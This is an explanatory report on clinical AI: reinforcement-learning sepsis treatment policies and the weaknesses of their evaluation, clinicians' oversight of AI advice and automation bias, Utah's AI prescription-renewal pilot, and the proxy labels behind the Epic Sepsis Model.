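Sepsis records are also longer than five steps, and those from Boston average about 14. Even if doctors had agreed with a policy half the time at every step, only one 14-step record in 16,384 would match it throughout. The method needs whole sequences that match because the reward comes only at the end. Gottesman and colleagues contrast this with blood-sugar control, where every step can earn its own reward.

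More records would ease that problem, but they would not supply information that nobody recorded. The weights, like the policy, depend only on the recorded state, which does not include swollen legs. In the earlier example, doctors gave fluid only to the dry patients. A policy of giving fluid to everyone in the same recorded state would match only those patients' records, so its score would be too high however many hospitals contributed data.

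### The 2018 result

The designers trained the AI Clinician 500 times on 80 per cent of the Boston admissions, each time with a different clustering of patients into states, and scored the resulting policies on the remaining 20 per cent. They kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate of its value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the value of the policy's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of the doctors' choices. The median estimates were 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors.

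Testing in separate hospitals was a strength, because a policy that scored well in Boston only by chance would probably not score well again elsewhere. The designers also had good reason to compare many clusterings. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, then reran the same clustering algorithm from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original one on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices. The same data and reward can therefore produce very different advice, and the designers have to rely on off-policy evaluation to identify the good advice.

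The size of the result is a reason to doubt it. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, a survivor with a 14-step record scores about 88, and one with a full 18-step record scores about 84. The AI Clinician's average of 84.5 implies that hardly anyone dies. If the test records averaged 14 steps, as the Boston ones did, the implied death rate is about 2 per cent. The same calculation gives about 18 per cent for the doctors, close to the 16.4 per cent of patients who actually died in those hospitals. A fall from 18 to 2 per cent would be extraordinary. The designers noted that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

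The spread of the estimates is also odd. The designers recalculated the score on 2,000 random resamplings of the data, and the middle half of the results ran from 84.3 to 87.7. The ends of that range are almost exactly the scores of a survivor with 18 steps and a survivor with 14. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if a handful of surviving patients carried nearly all the weight.

As simpler evidence, the designers also compared the doses doctors gave with those the system recommended. Doctors' vasopressor doses were very close to the recommended dose 58 per cent of the time, and their fluid doses 36 per cent of the time. Deaths were least common among patients whose doses matched the advice, and more common the further the doses were above or below it. But a doctor who gives much more vasopressor than recommended may be treating a much sicker patient, who would be more likely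 to die even at the right dose. Komorowski and colleagues later pointed out that the comparison also averaged the difference over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as having received the recommended treatment.

### Why no treatment scored well

The designers had also scored a policy of never giving either treatment. In most of the 500 models, it did better than the doctors. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues took this as a sign that either the model or the evaluation was flawed.

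Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the method using data from 5,366 Boston patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors, divided into one-hour windows. About 40 per cent of these patients had died, which corresponds to a score of 15 to 20 for the doctors. The best learned policy scored 40. They then examined its hourly recommendations for one patient. For about 15 hours, the policy recommended no treatment, although the patient's average blood pressure was often below the usual target of 65.

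They explained that importance sampling lets a policy avoid the hard cases. Some patients die despite good care, and their deaths count against the doctors. If the policy would have treated those patients differently, their records get almost no weight, so their deaths hardly affect its score.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-treatment score was not comparable with the others. To score that policy, weighted importance sampling discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals were on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the AI Clinician would have raised that to 30 per cent. They also called the single patient cherry-picked, and noted that the advice came from a different model trained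 on far fewer people. The patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggested to Komorowski and colleagues that some outside factor explained the case.

One patient proves little about the AI Clinician. But if that patient's doctors had a reason for not acting that the record omits, a policy trained on such records would learn from their inaction without access to the reason.

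The defence of the score is less convincing. Recommending more vasopressor shows that the policy isn't simply passive, but it doesn't show that the patients whose records matched the policy were as sick as the others. The weights can correct for this by counting the few very sick patients with matching treatment more heavily, but the data may contain no such patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that their own policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure. Doctors had treated most such patients aggressively, and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better because it had hardly ever been tried. The AI Clinician could recommend only fairly common actions, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

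The choice of estimator can also change which policy appears best. Gottesman and colleagues compared their learned policy with the doctors' decisions, random treatment and no treatment. The learned policy scored higher than the doctors under an estimator that relies partly on a model of the patients, but this possible advantage disappeared under another that does not use such a model. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) also warns about such comparisons, and adds that no-drug policies have scored well in several sepsis studies under the same methods researchers use to justify their learned policies.

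Jeter and colleagues also questioned the test on data from other hospitals. In Boston, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than the system recommended. In the other hospitals, patients who received up to 1.2 litres less than recommended were no more likely to die. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the Boston test set was much smaller and noisier, and that doctors do not know whether restricting fluid is harmful. This is a fair account of the medical uncertainty, but it also means that the larger dataset from the other hospitals gave little support to the system's advice to give patients more fluid than they had received.

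Part of the dispute was about whether doctors' decisions should be the standard for judging the AI Clinician. Nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, and Jeter and colleagues concluded that these patients had not needed the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this assumes the doctors were right. They argued that an AI system might find that more patients would benefit from a low dose, and cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment improved control of shock. Without an agreed specification of good treatment, a departure from what doctors do could be either an improvement or a mistake.

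The records may not contain enough information to tell which. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of the patients' illness would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Giving the models the doses that patients received in the meantime barely improved the predictions, and shuffling those doses among patients made little difference. Doctors' doses were hard to predict from the patients' condition, so they did vary, but the variation had little measurable effect on severity.

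Those results are preliminary, and a better model might show an effect. Severity over 18 hours is also a different outcome from survival over 90 days. But if the choice among doses that doctors commonly use makes so little difference, it is harder to believe that the AI Clinician could prevent nearly all the deaths, as its score implies.

### When the effect is recorded as the cause

Time windows can also confuse cause and effect before any evaluation begins, as in the insulin example. *Off by a Beat* (Tang et al., 2026) describes this error. If researchers pair a window's summary of the patient with a drug that doctors gave earlier in that window, the model treats the drug's effect as the reason for giving it.

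Suppose a patient's average blood pressure falls to 55 just after 08:00. At 09:00 a nurse starts norepinephrine, which works within minutes, and the pressure stays at 75 until 12:00. The average for the window from 08:00 to 12:00 is (1 × 55 + 3 × 75) / 4 = 70. The training data therefore show a patient with a pressure of 70, above the target of 65, who received a vasopressor, but not the low pressure that led the doctor to order it.

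Over many patients, this can reverse the advice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 patients have a pressure of 55 just after 08:00 and receive norepinephrine at 09:00. The pressure recovers in 70 of them, of whom 63 survive, and stays low in the other 30, of whom 15 survive. So 78 per cent survive with the drug. Suppose that only 60 per cent of similar patients survive without it. The data show the 70 who responded as having normal pressure, so the treated patients in the low-pressure group are only the 30 for whom the drug failed, and 50 per cent of them survived. A model will learn from this to withhold the drug from people with low pressure, who need it. It may also learn to give the drug to people with normal pressure, because 90 per cent of the treated patients recorded that way survived. Real states combine 48 variables, so the effect would be less clear-cut, but an evaluation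 that uses the same windows cannot detect it.

Jeter and colleagues had raised this possibility about the AI Clinician in 2019. They pointed out that blood pressure can fall sharply and recover after treatment within one four-hour window, so the system could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. If it paired each window's readings with doses from the same window, as they assumed, its training data contained this error. Komorowski and colleagues replied that doctors disagree about when to start vasopressors, and accepted that this first model could have learnt some incorrect decisions. Neither team measured how much of the AI Clinician's advice this timing problem had changed.

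Pairing the norepinephrine with the readings from 04:00 to 08:00 instead would not help, because this patient's pressure fell only after 08:00, so the fall would seem to follow the drug. Frost and colleagues found the same reversal in insulin records. They recommend keeping the actual times of decisions and using a form of reinforcement learning that allows for uneven gaps between them.

In Frost and colleagues' diabetes study, the misleadingly high scores came from fitted Q-evaluation, a form of off-policy evaluation that trains a second model to predict the total reward a policy would earn. For policies that aimed to improve on the simulated clinician, its predictions were fairly accurate when the records kept their original timings. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the errors on windowed records, since the original dataset contained 10 million steps. Frost and colleagues think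 the algorithms had learned actions that looked good only because the windows distorted the records, and that the same distortion then affected the evaluation.

### A narrower question about vasopressin

Reinforcement learning may be more useful for a smaller decision. Norepinephrine is the standard first vasopressor in septic shock, and doctors can add a second, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established the best time to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a system to decide only whether to start vasopressin, each hour for up to five days. The AI Clinician, by comparison, chooses among 25 options every four hours.

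The researchers trained the system on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others across the United States. In the outside hospitals, doctors had given vasopressin to 31 per cent of the patients, but the system would have given it to 87 per cent. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

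Under weighted importance sampling, the system came out 31 points ahead (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower (confidence interval 9 to 27 per cent) when doctors' decisions matched the system's.

This is stronger evidence than the AI Clinician had in 2018. The results were broadly consistent across three outside datasets, and the researchers ran checks that could have exposed a false association. In one check, they tested whether agreement with the system was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block, which the drug should not affect, and found no clear link.

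Part of the evidence for the system still depends on choices that other designers might have made differently. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, the organ-failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in shock. The researchers had to decide how much each should count, because the intention to help patients in shock does not determine how much a fall in lactate should count against a rise in blood pressure. When they gave all of them equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps, the association with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant.

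Unrecorded differences between patients could also explain the association. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that such a difference would have to be linked to both agreement with the system and mortality by a factor of about 1.46. A link of that size isn't especially strong for intensive care. The model left out the source of the infection and the time doctors took to control it, both of which can affect survival. Doctors also rarely matched the system's timing. Among 2,362 patients for whom the system recommended vasopressin and whose doctors gave it, only 14 per cent started it in the recommended hour.

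A system with only one treatment to offer may recommend it too often. Gottesman and colleagues saw this when they trained a system to decide only whether to intubate patients (put a tube into the windpipe so that a machine can help them breathe). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. Gottesman and colleagues concluded that it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care but could offer only intubation. The excess disappeared when they added fluid and vasopressors to its options. Something similar might partly explain why the vasopressin system would treat 87 per cent of patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues offer medical reasons why earlier vasopressin could help, including a relative shortage of the hormone in septic shock, but say that randomised trials would be needed before bedside use.

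### The AI Clinician at the bedside

When the 2018 paper appeared, Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the team planned to trial the AI Clinician in UK hospitals. The researchers began with a study called XP1, in which they showed off-duty intensive-care doctors batches of patient data with direct identifiers removed. This let them check the system's safety on recent British patients without using it to guide their care.

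The registry entry for the next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a plan to run the system in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. The 64 planned participants included both patients and the doctors who would evaluate the system. The researchers intended to exclude patients who were not expected to survive more than 24 hours or whose care plan ruled out vasopressors. Nurses would not take part until later studies. XP2 was meant to test whether the system could work on a busy ward and to prepare for a larger randomised trial that would measure whether patients did better.

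Imperial College London last updated the entry on 28 February 2023, the day the study was due to start, and expected the study to finish that June. One copy of the entry still lists the study as not yet enrolling, another lists its status as unknown, and neither includes results.

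## How decisions move from the clinician to the system

Much of the case for an advisory system such as the AI Clinician depends on the doctor, who can still see the swollen legs that the record leaves out. Burton and colleagues place advisory systems at the lower end of a scale of autonomy, but say that even there people delegate some or most of the decision while remaining responsible for acting on the result. If the doctor stops weighing the advice, decision authority, meaning who in practice decides what is done, passes to the system even though the formal rule stays the same.

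### Advice and independent judgement

Burton and colleagues point out that a doctor who forms her own opinion of the right treatment before taking the system's advice saves little work by using it, but if she accepts the advice without forming an opinion, the system is no longer advisory. They warn that busy doctors may come to rely on the system too much and stop questioning it. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. It is especially harmful in an advisory system because the specification leaves the hard cases to the doctor.

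A doctor who thinks for herself can still benefit from the system, since a second opinion can improve a decision without saving any time. Suppose a doctor and a system each choose the better of two treatments in 80 per cent of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 64 per cent of cases, both will be wrong in 4 per cent, and they will disagree in the other 32 per cent. If the doctor always keeps to her own choice or always accepts the system's, she will be right in 80 per cent of cases, the same as without the system. But if she can work out who is right in three quarters of the disagreements, she will be right in 88 per cent.

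The AI Clinician's advice is useful if the clinician also forms her own view and has a way to settle any disagreement between the two. For a sepsis dose, which has no agreed right answer, there may be no way to do so. The system also learned from doctors' records, so it may make some of the same mistakes they do, which would make its advice less useful. This problem is most serious for the kind of decision where the designers thought doctors most needed help.

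### How far a suggestion moves a dose

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how much the AI Clinician's advice influenced doctors. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each on a computer and asked them to set a rate of fluid and of vasopressor. Every doctor worked under four conditions: with no help, with the doses that other doctors had chosen, with the AI's suggestion, and with the AI's suggestion plus a simple explanation of which variables had counted most.

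When doctors saw the AI's suggestion, they chose fluid rates that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those chosen without help. The difference was 85 when the suggestion came with an explanation, and 70 when they saw other doctors' doses. Vasopressor rates differed by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute, respectively. These averages count changes in either direction, so they partly reflect ordinary disagreement among doctors. The shifts were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses.

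Some of the changes in dose may have been improvements, but there are signs that the doctors did not weigh the advice closely. They took about 80 seconds per case in every condition, so they apparently neither saved time by using the advice nor spent extra time checking it. Some said the variables in the explanations seemed physiologically implausible, which is a reason to discount a suggestion, yet suggestions with explanations changed doses about as much as those without. On average, the doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system between 2 and 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Neither their attitude to AI nor their rating of the explanations predicted how closely they followed the advice.

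The explanations in this experiment could hardly have protected doctors from bad advice about the man with swollen legs, although many people expect explanations to do this. They listed the variables that counted most. Such a list can contain only variables the system has, so it draws the doctor's attention to the record and away from what the record omits. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a basic form of explanation and that a fuller one might work differently.

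### Stopping dangerous advice

Another early experiment, in a simulation suite at Imperial College London, tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice, which Nagendran and colleagues did not test. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses each saw six simulated patients. They could examine a mannequin, read the monitor and the charts, and question a researcher who played the bedside nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose doses for the next hour, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and chose again. The doctor then said whether to stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two dangerous ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

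Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. In 92 per cent of the unsafe cases, they either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior opinion, which would probably also have led to it being stopped. In one unsafe case per doctor, the "nurse" then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior doctors, had intended to stop a dangerous dose but agreed to let it run.

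These are good results, but the conditions favoured the doctors. They had committed to a dose before they saw the advice, which a busy doctor on a ward may not do. A third of the advice was dangerous, so they had reason to stay alert. The errors were also extreme, whereas the AI Clinician recommends only fairly common doses, so its mistakes would tend to look ordinary. A normal dose of fluid for the man with swollen legs would not stand out on a screen, and a doctor would have to go back to the patient to see what was wrong with it.

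The eye-tracking data suggest that doctors might not go back to the clinical evidence to check an AI's advice. They looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with about 960 fixations on average, against 700 when it was safe. They did not look significantly more at the explanation, the charts, the monitor or the patient. They seem to have recognised that the number was strange without investigating how it had come about.

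Stopping so much safe advice also has a drawback. If one recommendation in 100 were dangerous, then out of every 1,000 recommendations, doctors who worked at these rates would stop about 8 dangerous ones and 287 safe ones. Some of the 287 objections would reflect reasonable disagreement about treatment, but a doctor who finds that nearly all her objections were unnecessary may start to object less.

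### Errors that look ordinary

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) provides recent evidence on inconspicuous errors in written documents. It describes a randomised trial in a children's emergency department, reported in October 2026. The researchers compared discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates with ones that a language model drafted and a doctor then checked. Of the 117 cases analysed, 58 had AI drafts.

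The drafts contained 22 additions that the child's record did not support, and doctors removed 18 of them. The model also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and doctors caught only six. The doctors were evidently reading the drafts, since they edited 48 of the 58. But a doctor who has just seen the child can easily notice an unsupported claim, whereas a wrong expansion reads like normal medical prose. For example, RA can stand for "room air" or "rheumatoid arthritis", and either phrase could plausibly appear in a discharge summary.

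The trial was small, covered one department, and found no seriously consequential discrepancy in the doctors' final records. It is useful because the researchers compared each draft with the signed version and so could count the errors that doctors had missed. Yesil points out that a count of edits cannot reveal these missed errors. A hospital that saw only that doctors had changed 83 per cent of the drafts might well conclude that the check was working.

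Review can also make a draft slightly worse. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports a study in which six emergency physicians at a South Korean hospital wrote notes for 50 cases, both by hand and by editing AI drafts. The edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones on every measure, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. But the edited notes scored lower for completeness than the original AI drafts, at 4.23 against 4.34 on a five-point scale. The physicians may have cut details they thought unnecessary. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to assume that a doctor's changes always improve a draft.

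How often doctors catch errors depends heavily on the kind of error and on which doctors are checking. The intensive-care doctors stopped 83 per cent of extreme doses in their own specialty. The doctors in the discharge trial caught 27 per cent of the wrong abbreviations. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent disagreed with incorrect AI advice about a skin problem. Designers who rely on doctors to catch errors need to know how often doctors catch the errors their own system makes, because a figure from another setting may be badly wrong.

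Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care staff at an American hospital group in early 2025. Seventy-nine per cent agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk. Three quarters would trust its advice for a stable patient, but only 44 per cent would for a critically ill one. This caution is sensible, but it may not protect patients. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors' attitudes to AI made no clear difference to how far they followed its advice.

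### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing prescription renewals without a doctor's decision. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic for a renewal. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but a state office can suspend some rules so that a company can try out an AI product under supervision. The plan is for doctors to review every renewal at first, and later only a sample.

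Eventually no doctor will review the system's prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy, so someone had to write down what a doctor would check. The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. They limit the system to a list of about 190 drugs, including contraceptives, drugs that prevent blood clots, and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

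Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then works through eight topics:

- the exact drug, dose and schedule
- the condition the drug is for
- whether the drug is working
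- side effects
- interactions with other drugs and supplements
- recent illnesses, changes in chronic conditions and any blood tests that are due
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

Finally, the system applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It must refer cases that fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or raise safety concerns. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. One clause requires referral when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", but gives no thresholds. Recognising that a case is complicated is itself a medical judgement, and the specification gives no method for making it.

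The agreement divides the doctors' review into phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each one afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The company must report how often doctors agree with the system, but the agreement sets no minimum rate.

Two hundred and fifty patients is a small number for a list this long. If each patient renewed one drug, each drug would be checked between one and two times on average, and most of the checks would be on the most common drugs. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives a different threshold of 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a far stronger test, but the signed text refers to patients.

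### What a renewing doctor notices

Renewing a prescription is more than clerical work, according to the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine. In a letter to Utah's medical board, it listed what a doctor may have to weigh, including new symptoms, laboratory results, other illnesses, whether the patient takes the drug as directed, and changes in the goals of treatment. It added that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse.

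Many of these items correspond to one of the eight topics, but the answers come from different sources. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this difference in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A full medical record may contain blood results, a blood pressure trend, a pregnancy, or a note that a specialist stopped the drug last month although the prescription is still active. It may also include a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone on a common type of antidepressant and which the patient may not volunteer. A pharmacy record shows only which drugs the patient has collected, so the system has to rely on patients for the rest.

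Imagine a man who has taken the blood thinner apixaban for two years and recently started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. His stools have turned dark, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding, but he doesn't connect this with either drug, so he says no when asked whether he has had any side effects. A doctor who heard about the knee might ask about his stools, or notice that he looked pale. Alan Smith, the chair of the medical board, raised the same danger in an interview with the Associated Press. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Smith often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed.

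The state responded by turning more of the doctor's judgement into rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that, before renewing apixaban or two similar drugs, the system should ask specifically about dark stools, unusual bruising, signs of bleeding in the brain, painkillers such as ibuprofen, and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would also need recent blood tests and regular visits. The office proposed further visits and tests for some steroids and for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

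Each of these rules closes part of the gap, but all of them came four months after launch, in response to objections from doctors and pharmacists on the state's licensing boards. The original list had passed a review by several clinical experts. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot excluded higher-risk medicines, yet the list contained flecainide and three drugs that can cause serious bleeding. The memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also describes recent blood results as relevant for metformin and statins, which are on the list. Doctors use the phrases "higher-risk" and "routine monitoring" without trouble, but people who apply them to a list of 190 drugs can disagree about which drugs they cover.

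A good argument for the system is that it should be compared with the care people actually receive, which is often hurried or absent. Doctronic noted in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. According to the memorandum, covering doctors may also work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give a short emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and for them the alternative to the chatbot may be running out of tablets.

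The memorandum also acknowledges the weakness in this comparison, which is that a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. The pilot covers long-term illness, where changes over time matter most. The rules may come close to what a hurried doctor does with a queue of requests, but they are further from what a careful doctor would do with the patient in the room, so the size of the gap depends on which of these the rules are meant to express. The office decided not to require access to medical records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

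### What the reviewing doctors can see

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the pilot to be suspended, and the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal. This is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it gives no evidence about what would happen once that review ends.

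Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the others, they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97 per cent of the recommendations. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because it did not cover renewals that the first doctor had approved.

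The doctors were also judging each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the system never asked the man on apixaban about his stools, his answer would be missing from the file, and a reviewer would probably approve the renewal too. High agreement shows that the system and doctors draw much the same conclusions from the same file, but it is little evidence that the file contains what a doctor would have found out. Tests of the AI Clinician on past records had the same limit. Automation bias may raise the agreement further because the reviewers are checking a finished recommendation, a concern the American College of Physicians also expressed.

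In the remaining 28 per cent of cases, the system did not recommend renewal. Doctors agreed with 69 per cent of these decisions and called the rest overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare patients unnecessary delays. But the doctors relied on the same file as the system, and some of the caution may be useful because that file is incomplete.

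In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) found little pre-launch evidence of how well Doctronic's system performed and no plans for independent evaluation. Doctronic had submitted a study to the state comparing the system's diagnoses with those of doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations, but diagnosis is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still right. The state has since started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page of updates, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists the removal of one drug, stronger requirements on medical records and a clearer process for certain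 other drugs.

In July, Perrone reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Around August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal. By then the state had set up a joint working group with the medical board. The agreement's initial term was 12 months from signing, so it was due to end in October 2026 unless the state granted the single extension the agreement allows.

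## Hospital risk scores trained on a substitute target

Utah's officials wrote their rules for prescription renewals in plain language, so doctors on the medical board could read them and object. The specification of a model that predicts illness is harder to see. Its developers label each past patient's record with an outcome and train the model to predict that label for new patients. If the records don't contain the outcome that matters, the developers need a substitute target, a measurable quantity for the model to predict instead. The AI Clinician's reward similarly used survival to day 90 as a substitute for a good recovery. Two widely used American tools, one that warns of sepsis and one that selects patients for extra care, show how much the choice of target matters.

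### What the Epic Sepsis Model learned to predict

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff. Since staff already treat the sepsis they recognise, alerts are most valuable for patients whose sepsis they have missed. Epic describes identifying these patients as the model's purpose.

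To train the model, Epic needed to know which past patients had had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed them, but Singh pointed out that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

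Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, but staff recognise only 80 of them. The hospital never bills the other 20 for sepsis, so the training data label them as not having it. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would flag the 80 patients staff had already found and none of the 20 they had missed.

A real model might do better than that, because missed patients may have the same fast pulse and low blood pressure as recognised ones. A model given only these measurements would have trouble telling the two groups apart and would give both high scores. But Epic also included antibiotics as an input. A feverish patient on antibiotics is more likely to get a sepsis code than one without them, so the model could improve its predictions by using the staff's treatment decisions.

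### A thousand admissions

In 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

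With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 33 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity). Of the patients it flagged, 12 per cent had sepsis (its positive predictive value).

At the rates in the Michigan study, about 66 of every 1,000 patients admitted to a ward would develop sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them and miss the other 44. It would also flag 159 patients without sepsis, for a total of 181. Staff would already be giving timely antibiotics to all but about five of the 22, so the alert might improve care for roughly one in every 38 patients it flagged.

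Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the study because the researchers had used a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more than 44 cases. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which measures ranking across all thresholds. The point about local tuning is stronger, and Epic built it into its next model. Epic also cited work at the University of Colorado's hospitals, which, according to MedCity News (2021), found the model more accurate than the warning score already in use there.

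Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients in the study whom staff might otherwise have missed. These are the five per 1,000 on the ward. Finding them could well justify almost 7,000 alerts if staff check every one, but people tend to stop checking alarms that are usually false. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to workload.

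Singh accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) notes that another hospital's evaluation, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83. The patients also differed, so the definition may not explain all of the difference from 0.63. But a test that uses the same kind of label as the training data is unlikely to reveal that the label was a poor choice.

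### Accuracy before anyone acts

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model was relying on signs that staff already suspected sepsis, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement as signs of suspicion. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers then evaluated the model three times, using less of each record each time.

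| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

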